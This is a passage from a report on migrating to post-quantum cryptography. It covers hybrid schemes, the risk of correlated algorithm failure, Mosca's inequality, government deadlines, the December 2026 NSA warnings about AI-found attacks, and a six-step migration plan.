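The company also predicts that encryption will fail completely and without warning. SIKE did fail that way, but HAWK lost only part of its strength, and SHA-1 weakened over 12 years. In *The fortress that wasn't*, Zaaiman (2026) points out that old algorithms fell to mathematical shortcuts and never to brute force. Larger keys can make up for a small shortcut, but only a second, different algorithm helps against a devastating one.

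### Using two algorithms at once

Many browsers and servers already use a hybrid scheme for key establishment. It combines X25519, an elliptic-curve method, with ML-KEM-768, the middle version of ML-KEM:

1. The browser sends a 32-byte X25519 value and a 1,184-byte ML-KEM public key.
2. The server replies with its own 32-byte X25519 value and a 1,088-byte ML-KEM ciphertext.
3. Each side now has two shared secrets, one from each algorithm. It joins them end to end and feeds the result into a hash-based function, which produces the keys that encrypt the traffic.

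An attacker who breaks only ML-KEM or only X25519 learns one of the two secrets but can't compute the final keys without the other. The exchange takes 2,336 bytes, compared with 2,272 for ML-KEM-768 alone, so X25519 adds less than 3%. The bigger drawback is complexity, because engineers have to maintain two algorithms and test how they work together.

In a hybrid signature, the signer signs the same message with both algorithms, and the verifier accepts it only if both signatures are valid. If the verifier accepted either signature, a forger would need to break only the weaker algorithm, and the system would be less secure than the stronger algorithm alone. But requiring both means that a bug that makes either algorithm reject valid signatures will stop the whole system.

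Adding a 64-byte elliptic-curve signature to the smallest ML-DSA signature gives a total of 2,484 bytes. Adding the smallest SLH-DSA signature instead gives 10,276 bytes, which is acceptable for a software update but large for a web connection.

Keypoint Intelligence describes a move towards hybrid signatures in the BIOS, the software that starts a computer. These signatures combine RSA with LMS, a hash-based scheme. An LMS signer has a limited number of one-time keys, and reusing one can allow forgeries. A manufacturer that signs a few updates a year can keep track of which keys it has used, but this would be much harder on a busy web server.

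### Why recorded traffic needs protection first

Suppose a hospital sends patient records over the internet in 2027, and they must stay secret until 2047. Replacing its algorithms in 2030 won't protect a copy that an eavesdropper recorded in 2027, so a second algorithm can only protect the records if the hospital uses it when sending them.

A signature only has to resist forgery until verifiers stop accepting its key. Courtenay and Puka (2026), in *Post-quantum cryptography is not a future problem*, say this is why a US executive order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2030 to move key establishment in high-value systems to post-quantum cryptography, and until 2031 to move signatures.

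EG Nadhan of QuantaCyber sees signatures as the greater danger. In ITWeb's *Invest in crypto agility to get ahead of quantum risk* (2026), Nadhan warns of "trust now, forge later" and says that fake updates and system commands threaten safety more than data theft does. A forged command to a pumping station could do more harm than a leaked file, but only if the station still accepts the broken key. A device whose verification key can't be changed therefore needs strong protection from the start, just as long-lived secrets do.

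### When do both algorithms fail?

Suppose one algorithm has a 5% chance of failing over some period and another has a 2% chance. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1%. A hybrid of the two would be 20 times less likely to fail than the better algorithm alone.

That figure no longer holds if a single event can break both algorithms. Let *c* be the chance of such an event. If the algorithms' total chances of failure stay at 5% and 2%, and all other failures are independent, the chance that both fail is *c* + (0.05 − *c*)(0.02 − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

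| Chance of an event that breaks both | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% |
| 0.5% | 0.57% |
| 1% | 1.04% |
| 2% | 2.00% |

A shared cause with a 0.1% chance of occurring nearly doubles the risk of a double failure, and one with a 1% chance makes it ten times as high. In the last row, the second algorithm never fails without the first, so the hybrid is no safer than the second algorithm alone. Improving one algorithm hardly helps once a shared cause accounts for most of the risk. With *c* at 1%, cutting the weaker algorithm's total risk from 5% to 2.5% only lowers the chance of a double failure from 1.04% to 1.02%.

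Shared mathematics is one such cause. A hybrid of ML-DSA and FN-DSA would combine two signature schemes that both depend on structured lattices. RSA and elliptic curves look different, but Shor's algorithm breaks both. A system can also depend on one kind of mathematics for two separate jobs. Morton's *Post-quantum cryptography after the lattice papers* (2026) and Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* explain that the November 2026 lattice papers concern both ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

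The popular combination of X25519 and ML-KEM has a related limit, because a large quantum computer would break X25519 and leave only ML-KEM to protect the traffic. The hospital's records from 2027 would then be no safer than if the hospital had used ML-KEM alone. Until such a computer exists, X25519 protects against attacks on ML-KEM by ordinary computers and against mistakes in ML-KEM software.

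Software can also make two unrelated algorithms fail together. In 2008 a researcher discovered that a faulty change to the Debian operating system had left its random-number generator able to produce only 32,768 possible keys of a given type and size on a given kind of machine. Any two algorithms that drew their secrets from that generator would both have failed, however sound their mathematics. In 2014 the Heartbleed bug let attackers read parts of a server's memory, where a hybrid scheme would have kept both its secrets.

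Organisations can reduce this risk by using code from separate teams and running it in separate processes or on separate devices. This doesn't help if the teams started from the same reference code. Most projects can't afford it everywhere, but a certificate authority's master key probably justifies the expense.

### Backups based on codes and hashes

HQC, NIST's code-based backup for ML-KEM, has to send much more data. All the post-quantum versions in this table are aimed at category 3:

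| Key establishment | Mathematical basis | Public key, bytes | Reply, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 | Elliptic curve | 32 | 32 |
| ML-KEM-768 | Structured lattices | 1,184 | 1,088 |
| HQC-3 | Error-correcting codes | about 4,500 | about 9,000 |
| FrodoKEM-976 | Unstructured lattices | about 15,600 | about 15,800 |
| Classic McEliece 460896 | Error-correcting codes | 524,160 | 156 |

An exchange that used both ML-KEM-768 and HQC-3 would take nearly 16 kilobytes. That would matter little to a hospital transferring an archive, but it would be a burden on millions of short web connections. Classic McEliece has an enormous public key, but two offices that communicate for years could exchange public keys once and then send only 156 bytes each time they set up a new shared secret.

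HQC isn't ready yet. Daily Maverick reports that NIST's fourth, backup standard should arrive in 2027. Until then, ML-KEM is NIST's only finished post-quantum standard for general key establishment, so an organisation that wants to pair it with another standardised algorithm has to choose an older one.

Signatures are in a better position because the hash-based SLH-DSA is already a final standard. Its public keys are only 32 to 64 bytes, but signatures in the compact versions range from 7,856 to 29,792 bytes. Producing the smallest signature takes about two million hashes, so signing is slow, but verifying it takes only a few thousand. SLH-DSA therefore suits software updates, which a company signs once and millions of devices check.

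Hash functions may also be harder for AI models to attack. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) argues this about symmetric cryptography, which includes ciphers and hash functions. Mythos Preview improved the attack on seven rounds of AES, but Aumasson considers its failure to find a stronger attack perhaps more significant. He co-designed the scheme behind SLH-DSA, so he has a stake in the question, and one failed search is modest evidence. But hash functions are designed to avoid the kind of algebraic structure exploited in the HAWK attack, and decades of human effort also suggest that they are hard to break.

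SLH-DSA is not a fully independent backup, because ML-KEM and ML-DSA also use hash functions internally. A serious break of the SHA-3 family could damage all three standards, though nothing published in 2026 suggests that such a break is near.

### Larger keys as a margin

Choosing a larger parameter set than necessary leaves a security margin in case attacks improve. Someone who needed only category 1 security but had chosen HAWK-1024 would still have had it after Anthropic's attack. However, the public key and signature together would have been more than twice as large as with HAWK-512.

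For the existing standards, the price of the extra margin is moderate:

| Standard | Smallest version, bytes | Largest version, bytes |
|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM, public key and ciphertext | 1,568 | 3,136 |
| ML-DSA, public key and signature | 3,732 | 7,219 |

Kyber's designers, whose scheme became ML-KEM, estimated that the best attacks they knew would take about 2<sup>215</sup> gates against the middle version and 2<sup>287</sup> against the largest. Moving from the middle version to the largest adds about 72 bits of security and 864 bytes per exchange. If researchers published two improvements a year and each removed three bits, the added 72 bits would be gone in 12 years.

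Lattice attacks have improved in small steps. In *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog, Daniel J. Bernstein gives the example of a 2010 paper that proposed lattices of 256 dimensions and estimated that breaking them would take about 2<sup>150</sup> operations. Later papers lowered that estimate a few bits at a time, and the total reduction was so large that the designers of FrodoKEM, which builds on the 2010 proposal, moved to much larger dimensions. Bernstein also points to two further speedups, in October and December 2025.

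Larger parameters are a good defence against this kind of steady progress, but almost none against a breakthrough like the attack on SIKE.

### Making each key less valuable

Some attacks take a long time for each key. Suppose an attacker needs four weeks to recover a website's signing key. If the site's certificate lasts 90 days, the attacker could impersonate the site for up to 62 days. If the certificate lasts six days and the site changes its key at every renewal, each certificate expires weeks before the attacker can recover its key. But the site then has to renew about 60 times a year instead of four, and an outage of a few days at the certificate authority could take it offline.

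A short key lifetime limits how much recorded traffic an attacker can read with each recovered key, but it doesn't limit how long the attacker can spend recovering that key. If a server creates a new key for every connection, reading a million recorded connections takes a million key recoveries, though the attacker may be able to share some of the work between them, as in the Logjam attack.

Limiting how much data is encrypted under one key can also block an attack completely. The attack on seven-round AES needs 2<sup>105</sup> blocks encrypted under the same key. A system that changes keys after 2<sup>40</sup> blocks, or 16 tebibytes, would never encrypt that many under one key. The cr.yp.to blog describes a more realistic danger in an early version of FrodoKEM. If people sent 2<sup>40</sup> ciphertexts to a single public key, a large-scale attack that is feasible today could decrypt one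 of them. The designers renamed that version "ephemeral FrodoKEM" and published a revised one for general use.

An organisation can also divide its data among many keys. Anthropic's attack on HAWK-256 took about 355 core-hours per key, which would cost roughly $18 at five cents a core-hour. If an encryption scheme were equally weak and a hospital used a single key for all its records, an attacker could read them all for $18. With separate keys for 10,000 patients, the attacker would have to pay about $180,000. That might deter a petty criminal but not a government, and the hospital would have 10,000 keys to store and back up. Separate keys also don't help if one master key, protected by the same weak algorithm, encrypts all the others.

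### Should the older algorithm stay?

Cryptographers broadly agree that a well-made hybrid exchange is at least as hard to break as its stronger half, but they disagree about whether the older half is worth keeping. The dispute came to a head in June 2026, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet protocol standards, was considering a document on using ML-KEM alone in TLS.

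Bernstein opposes this and compares the elliptic curve to a seatbelt, which takes little effort to use and limits the damage from a crash. His strongest argument is that the reference code for Kyber has needed three rounds of emergency patches for timing attacks, in which an attacker learns secrets from how long a computation takes. Most ML-KEM libraries needed patches for the first two flaws, known together as KyberSlash. An attacker who used these flaws to recover an ML-KEM secret would still have had to break the elliptic curve to read a hybrid connection.

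Bernstein quotes a defender of using ML-KEM alone, who replied that the risk wasn't severe because nobody knew of an attack that used the block structure of ML-KEM's lattices to beat the best general lattice attacks. The defender also cited a proof that, for large enough lattices, breaking random keys is at least as hard as solving the worst cases of a related lattice problem, and said that RSA and elliptic curves had no such proof.

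Bernstein disputes both points. A February 2026 paper reports saving a few bits against ML-KEM by exploiting that structure. The proof applies only to lattices far larger than ML-KEM's. A careful attempt to reduce the required size still left it well above 10,000 dimensions, and ML-KEM uses at most 1,024. Elliptic curves also have a simpler guarantee of the same kind. No key on a given curve is harder to break than a typical one, because an attacker can add a random multiple of the base point to any public point, solve the resulting random problem and subtract the random multiplier from the answer.

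Lattices with a single block once seemed a sound basis for cryptography, but a fast quantum attack has since broken a well-known 2009 encryption system built on them. Kyber's designers used several blocks partly in response to such attacks. In June, Bernstein also asked whether the attacks would eventually extend to lattices with several blocks. Five months later, the quantum algorithm in Anthropic's lattice papers did this in theory, though it would need far too many resources to be practical.

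Bernstein is not neutral. He designed the curve behind X25519, co-designed a lattice scheme that lost to Kyber, and was urging people to oppose the IETF document. The attack improvements he lists save only a few bits of work and come nowhere near breaking ML-KEM. But his case doesn't depend on ML-KEM being weak, because the elliptic curve adds just 64 bytes per connection and is worth keeping even if there is only a small chance that it will be needed.

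Official advice differs by country. The positions below all date from before the HAWK attack:

| Agency | Position on hybrids |
|---|---|
| NSA (United States), 2024 | Not required for security; accepts them where protocols or compatibility demand it |
| BSI (Germany), 2025 | Recommends combining ML-KEM with an older algorithm |
| ANSSI (France), 2023 | Expects hybrids until about 2030 and makes them optional afterwards |
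| NCSC (United Kingdom), 2024 | Accepts them as a temporary step towards post-quantum algorithms alone |

The NSA relies on a large security margin rather than a variety of algorithms. For national security systems it specifies the largest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and it says it has confidence in them. It has also argued that hybrids add complexity, and that security products fail more often because of software or configuration mistakes than because of broken algorithms. The advice covers America's own classified systems, so giving it would be reckless if the NSA knew of a practical attack. Some critics still distrust it because the agency also breaks foreign codes.

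Britain objects that hybrids may require two migrations, one to the combination and another to remove the older algorithm once quantum computers make it useless. The German and French agencies give more weight to how new the quantum-resistant schemes are. Both make an exception for hash-based signatures, which they consider mature enough to use alone. France's position will soon affect more buyers because in 2027 ANSSI will stop certifying security products that lack quantum-resistant encryption, according to ITWeb.

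Bernstein and the NSA both start from the fact that software has bugs, but they reach opposite conclusions about hybrids. Which argument is better depends on where a hybrid would introduce new bugs. Bernstein has the better argument for browsers, which already contain elliptic-curve code that people have tested for years, so a hybrid adds little beyond joining two secrets and hashing them. The NSA's concern is more serious for a new chip with very little memory, because engineers would have to add and protect a second algorithm from scratch.

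### What AI changes on each side

The HAWK break strengthens the case for hybrids, because a model took 60 hours to find a weakness that specialists had missed. ML-KEM has had much more scrutiny than HAWK, but it is much younger than elliptic-curve cryptography, which dates from 1985. Implementation flaws are another reason to use hybrids. Anthropic says Mythos Preview also found such flaws in several major cryptographic libraries. Attackers with similar models can look for mistakes in new post-quantum code, although developers can use the same models to find them first.

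AI has also weakened confidence in the older half of hybrid encryption. *Anthropic AI model discovers flaws in sophisticated encryption* (The New Statesman, 2026) reports that eight large technology companies, including Apple and Microsoft, called for stronger encryption standards around the time of the NSA's December warning. If the unconfirmed accounts of an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves are right and the attack extends to X25519, today's most common hybrid could soon offer little more security than ML-KEM alone. It would be no weaker than ML-KEM, but supporters of a single algorithm could fairly question whether the hybrid justifies its extra code.

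Palo Alto Networks' *The AI-Quantum Convergence* recommends that systems support the broadest range of strong algorithms. That is good advice for keeping replacements available, but accepting many algorithms on a live connection invites downgrade attacks. A hybrid avoids this problem as long as both sides of the connection require both algorithms.

AI progress could be a shared cause of failure. A company that builds a much better model can use it to attack lattices, error-correcting codes and elliptic curves in the same week, so breaks in unrelated algorithms might come close together. The 0.1% in the earlier example would then be too optimistic, even for a hybrid whose algorithms share no mathematics or software. This is a reason to combine algorithms that differ as much as possible, and to prefer hash-based signatures where their size is acceptable.

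For most connections, it makes sense to keep X25519 beside ML-KEM for now, because removing it saves almost nothing and the reports about elliptic curves remain unconfirmed. Secrets that must last for decades need more protection, since a quantum computer would eventually break X25519. Once the HQC standard is final, a hospital could also use HQC for its archive transfers. An eavesdropper with a quantum computer would then have to break both the lattice-based ML-KEM and the code-based HQC to read the records.

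## How should an organisation plan its migration now?

An organisation that still relies on RSA or elliptic curves should start replacing them now, beginning with the connections that carry the data it must keep secret longest. It should also prepare to replace the new algorithms one day, because AI models may weaken those too. That risk is not a reason to delay the current migration.

### The case for waiting

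Managers have legitimate reasons to wait. HAWK, SIKE and Rainbow all failed after years of review, and Anthropic's lattice papers of November 2026 lowered its own long-term confidence in the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. An organisation that spends four years installing ML-DSA might then have to replace it.

Better options are also on the way. The HQC standard should arrive in 2027, Let's Encrypt plans to offer ML-DSA certificates in February, and organisations that move late can learn from the mistakes of those that moved early. Rushing also carries risks. Soghoian fears an upgrade on the scale of the Y2K effort without its years of planning and testing. He cites the recent outage at the US Federal Aviation Administration as an example of the havoc that network changes can cause.

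A manager who delays migration for fear that the new algorithms have an undiscovered flaw is keeping old ones with a known fatal flaw. Cryptographers have known since 1994 how a large quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic curves, and the only obstacle is the difficulty of building one. By contrast, Anthropic's new quantum attack on ML-KEM would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations, and nobody has published a practical attack that runs on ordinary computers.

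Waiting also has no clear end, because a manager who waits to see whether ML-KEM withstands attacks by the AI models of 2027 will then have the same reason to wait for the models of 2028.

For key establishment, a hybrid of ML-KEM and X25519 removes most of the risk of migrating now. If ML-KEM fails, the organisation's traffic is about as safe as if it had waited to migrate.

Waiting makes sense for some systems. An office gains little by upgrading a printer it will scrap in 2028, and few websites can get a post-quantum certificate yet. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports that, according to Shachar Hirshberg, who runs the security company Artemis, 95% of the certificates the company sees across its customers use 2,048-bit RSA and none are post-quantum. The lack of post-quantum certificates is partly due to limited supply from certificate authorities.

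### Mosca's inequality

How urgently an organisation needs to migrate depends on its data. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, devised the usual test, which Dustin Moody's slides present as a timeline. Some of the data is at risk if *x* + *y* > *z*, where *x* is how many years the migration will take, *y* is how many years the data must stay secret and *z* is how many years it will be until somebody can break the old algorithm.

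The organisation can use the same numbers to calculate how much traffic it exposes. Data sent *t* years from now must stay secret until year *t* + *y*, so an eavesdropper who recorded it can read it too early if *t* + *y* is greater than *z*. The organisation keeps sending vulnerable traffic until year *x*, so it exposes *x* + *y* − *z* years of traffic, up to a maximum of *x*, or none if the result is negative.

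The table applies this to three invented cases. Each organisation either starts at once or waits three years, which adds three to *x*.

| Data | Migration time | Must stay secret for | Exposed if the break comes in 10 years: start now / wait | Exposed if the break comes in 5 years: start now / wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop orders | 3 years | 1 year | none / none | none / 2 years |
| Product designs | 4 years | 8 years | 2 years / 5 years | 4 years / 7 years |
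| Patient records | 4 years | 20 years | 4 years / 7 years | 4 years / 7 years |

The shop can wait if the break is ten years away, but the hospital can't, because each year of delay exposes another year of patient records whichever date is right.

Nobody knows *z*. It used to depend mainly on progress in building quantum computers, but a mathematical attack that runs on ordinary computers would matter just as much, and whichever comes first determines *z*. An organisation should therefore check its plan against an early date as well as a likely one.

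Even if the hospital starts today, it exposes all the records it sends during its four-year migration. The only remedy is to reduce *x*, which can differ between systems. If the hospital upgrades the link that carries patient records within three months, it exposes three months of that traffic instead of four years. It can then take longer over systems whose data matters less.

### What if the replacement fails midway?

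Mosca's inequality assumes that the new algorithm stays secure. Suppose the hospital spreads a $10 million budget evenly over four years, but after two years researchers weaken its chosen algorithm so badly that it has to switch. Suppose also that 70% of the spending went on an inventory, automated certificate renewal and hardware with spare memory, which are useful with any algorithm. The hospital loses the other 30% of the $5 million it has spent, or $1.5 million. If the chance of this happening is 10%, the expected loss is $150,000, or 1.5% of the budget.

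Switching algorithms would also delay the migration. If it adds a year, the migration has a 90% chance of taking four years and a 10% chance of taking five, an average of 4.1 years. A hospital that waits three years before starting will finish in year seven, and the algorithm it picks can still fail.

Even if it could reuse none of its early work, the hospital that started at once would lose two years and finish in year six. Waiting would let it finish earlier only if the algorithm failed after year three and the hospital could reuse almost none of its work.

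These figures are only illustrative, but a manager can partly control the most important one, the share of work that carries over. It is high if the organisation can change its algorithms through a central policy, and low if it buys thousands of devices with ML-DSA fixed in their chips.

### The official deadlines

Governments have already set end dates for the systems they control. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, on protecting the country against advanced cryptographic attacks. Matishak and Martin report that it sets deadlines for federal agencies. NIST followed in October with a roadmap, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, which covers the methods that agencies need to replace and how the transition will proceed. Pogorelec traces the final federal target of 2035 to the earlier National Security Memorandum 10.

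The rules are stricter for national security systems, which handle classified and military information. The NSA (2026) published the dates for these systems on 1 October. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the EU's member states published their timetables in 2025, as guidance rather than law.

| Who must or should act | Date | What they should have done |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | From 2027 | Ensure that all new commercial systems can support quantum-resistant algorithms |
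| | 2030 | Phase out old systems that can't |
| US federal high-value and high-impact systems | End of 2030 | Move key establishment |
| | 2031 | Move signatures |
| All US federal agencies | 2035 | Finish migrating |
| UK organisations | 2028 | Find their cryptography and make a plan |
| | 2031 | Move the highest-priority systems |
| | 2035 | Finish migrating |
| EU member states | End of 2026 | Begin national plans |
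| | End of 2030 | Move high-risk uses |
| | End of 2035 | Move medium-risk uses, and as many others as feasible |

Most private companies have no legal duty to meet the American dates, but the dates will affect many of them. A software company that sells to a federal agency has to meet the agency's deadline and will probably ship the same product to its other customers.

An organisation that starts now, in January 2027, has nine years until the end of 2035, the latest of these dates. Migrations have historically taken 10 to 20 years, so an organisation that moves at that pace will still be late.

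The dates are also likely to move earlier, since governments set all of them before the events of December. On 3 December, NIST told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans and to put high-risk and critical systems first. Soghoian notes that the agency also promised a faster timetable soon for retiring the older algorithms. In March, Google had already moved its recommended deadline to 2029, according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026).

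### What did the December warnings reveal?

The NSA (2026) issued a warning on 2 December to owners and suppliers of national security systems, citing the AI companies' private disclosures, the threat from quantum computers and adversaries' collection of encrypted data. It did not name the companies or the affected algorithms, or estimate the computing power an attack would need. Edoardo Persichetti, who researches mathematical cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning "quite rare" in an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

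In a joint statement that day, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office said they had consulted the companies before concluding that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". They gave no other basis for this judgement. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) suggests the quoted phrase could mean that an attack is barely practical and only a few organisations could afford to run it.

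Eight companies then endorsed the government's guidance: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. The two-sentence appeal in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) urges organisations to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards "as soon as possible" and says the companies are helping with the change. It gives no evidence or deadline and does not mention the discoveries.

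Google took the most concrete step by setting a March 2027 deadline for certificate authorities' P-256 keys. It cited "increased urgency" and "emerging attacks" but did not describe an attack or say that anyone had broken the curve. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is also moving away from P-256, according to TechCentral's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used encryption standard* (2026).

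#### The evidence about P-256

Valsorda argues from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves are in trouble. The agency told operators to look for algorithms outside its approved lists. Its examples included all elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, which means P-256 is among them. They also included a signature method usually built on another 256-bit curve, and pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses curves of about the same strength. RSA was not among the examples, and the NSA accepted 3,072-bit RSA and P-384 as temporary choices.

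Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers. A new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without much better quantum computers, and the NSA reported no such advance.

The NSA could have written much the same list without any new discovery. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance does not describe the listed algorithms as broken, and that none of them is approved for national security systems.

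The most likely explanation for Google's decision to remove its P-256 keys is that it has specific reasons to worry about P-256. General concern about quantum computers does not explain why Google is removing only those keys, because a large quantum computer would also break P-384 and RSA, and Google's preferred replacements include P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA. It also does not explain the 102-day deadline.

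Even so, the week's announcements may all rest on the same unpublished research, so they do not count as several independent confirmations. The NSA relied on disclosures from AI companies. The eight companies that endorsed the government's guidance include the two that have confirmed making discoveries. Google's announcement links to the NSA's advisory. Google's decision deserves extra weight because Chrome will show full-page warnings on sites that fail to change, which will hurt Google if the decision is wrong.

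The most useful missing fact is how much computation the attack needs. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), a personal blog post, asks how badly the curve is weakened and answers "No idea". Cryptographers have counted on P-256 for about 128 bits of security. If an attack reduced that to 90 bits, a million processors each performing a billion operations a second would need about 39,000 years to recover one key. At 70 bits, they would need two weeks. Cryptographers might call the curve broken in both cases, but only the 70-bit case would be an emergency.

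Cloudflare's Matthew Prince advised people to "assume anything that uses RSA" is affected (Constantin, 2026, *Prince*). He then retreated to "follow the NSA guidelines" (Shostack, 2026, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*), which conflicts with his first advice because the guidelines still accept RSA as a stopgap.

Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories. According to Soghoian, Joyce calls the migration a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. Most organisations should plan on that basis. They should stop relying on 256-bit curves alone, but no public evidence justifies switching off working systems immediately.

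### Are the sceptics right?

Some experts think the alarm itself is the problem, including Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland who has long doubted the quantum threat. In *On the persistence of lachrymatory lupines in cryptography*, he objects to crying wolf over two cryptographic scares in one week.

In *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer, an Abacus, and a Dog* (2025), Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus matched the published records for factoring numbers on quantum computers. The dog barked three times to give 3 as a factor of 15. Their serious point was that the record-setting experiments used numbers chosen or prepared to make the factors easy to find, and that the records are therefore no evidence that anyone is getting closer to breaking RSA.

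Gutmann has also argued for years that attackers usually go around cryptography instead of breaking it. They steal passwords, exploit software bugs and trick employees. If that is right, a hospital that takes engineers off security patches to replace its algorithms may become easier to attack. The replacement code can also contain new bugs, as the timing leaks in early Kyber software showed. And managers who have responded to several false alarms may ignore a real one.

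The sceptics were right about the week's first scare, since Anthropic's lattice attack was purely theoretical. Keenan Skelly, who runs Divergent Labs, told gHale that "a galactic-sized attack met a planet-sized overreaction". The experts in Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, also saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to move quickly.

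Gutmann's doubts about quantum computers are less relevant to the second scare, which probably concerns an attack by ordinary computers. The lack of public evidence is not very reassuring either, because the companies and the government chose to keep the evidence private.

His argument about priorities is stronger. Valsorda, who considers the NSA's warning urgent, also concedes that flaws letting attackers run their own code on a server might still matter more than cryptography. An organisation with unpatched servers should patch them first. But many organisations can turn on a hybrid key exchange in software they already have, which takes little time away from patching. If the alarm proves false, most of them will simply have made a necessary change early.

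### A plan in six steps

Most organisations should set their priorities in this order. Different teams can work on several steps at once.

1. **Make an inventory.** For each system, record the algorithms, how long the data must stay secret, how long the keys will stay in use and who can change them. These entries supply the numbers for Mosca's inequality, and without them people tend to start with the systems they know best. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told gHale that companies should also list algorithms they used in the past and earlier incidents involving encrypted data. A hospital can't protect an encrypted archive that thieves copied in 2022, but it can work out whose records are in it.

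2. **Protect key establishment for long-lived secrets.** Move web services to TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, and turn on the hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM. This comes early because no later upgrade can protect traffic that somebody has already recorded. The NSA used to discourage hybrids, but its December guidance allows this one. Valsorda takes that as a sign of hurry, since it is the most widely available option.

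3. **Use finalised standards, not candidates.** ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are final. Engineers can test a candidate in a laboratory, but its designers may change it between rounds or withdraw it in a day, as HAWK's did. A company that had already shipped HAWK in its products would have had to replace it in every one.

4. **Replace long-lived signing keys.** Start with the keys that sign firmware and those fixed in hardware, then move on to certificate authorities. A device that stays in service for 15 years with a fixed key will accept forged updates for its last five years if someone breaks the algorithm in year ten. Skelly notes that such devices include laptops, routers and the badge reader at the front door, and that replacing them takes money most organisations haven't budgeted.

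5. **Put replaceable algorithms into supplier contracts.** Skelly advises asking every supplier for a written post-quantum roadmap and treating the lack of one as an answer. The NSA wants new systems to have enough processing power and memory for future algorithms. A contract could require the supplier to replace any algorithm that NIST withdraws within a fixed time and at an agreed price. It could also require a device to have room for SLH-DSA's larger signatures, even if it uses ML-DSA at first. A buyer has the most bargaining power before paying.

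6. **Rehearse a second migration.** Choose a successor for each new algorithm, such as SLH-DSA for ML-DSA, and HQC for ML-KEM once its standard is final. Then switch a test system over and measure how long it takes. The result replaces a guess about *x* with a measurement. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, likewise treats agility, not faith in any single algorithm, as the real measure of readiness.

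### Where experts disagree about the order

The NSA puts the inventory first, whereas Valsorda's list starts with dropping 256-bit curves from key exchange as soon as possible. A large organisation may need months to finish an inventory, but it already knows where its main web servers are, so it should upgrade those while it looks for everything else.

Sources disagree more sharply about whether signatures can wait. The US executive order gives agencies an extra year for signatures, and Valsorda still advises starting with key exchange. But he says post-quantum signatures have gone from "a later thing to a now thing". In its press release, the NSA singled out firmware signatures and keys fixed in hardware, and Google's first firm deadline after the warning was for signing keys.

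The right order depends partly on the undisclosed attack. If somebody can soon recover 256-bit elliptic-curve keys, forgers could use them at once, and replacing signatures would be as urgent as protecting recorded traffic from later decryption. The order also depends on the organisation. A hospital with a large archive should start with key establishment. A company that makes controllers for pumping stations should start with firmware signatures, because every unit it ships with an old fixed key is another it will have to replace.

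For the same reason, supplier contracts should sometimes come first. A city about to buy 10,000 electricity meters should settle the contract terms before it finishes its inventory, because the meters may stay in use for 15 years.

Experts also differ on what to do where ML-DSA isn't available yet. The NSA accepts either 3,072-bit RSA or P-384, and Valsorda thinks both might be fine for a while. In his first warning, Prince suggested distrusting both RSA and elliptic curves. Where either stopgap would work, RSA looks safer, because P-384 is an elliptic curve and an attack on P-256 might extend to it. But a large quantum computer would break both, so when the organisation installs a stopgap, it should also set a date for replacing it.
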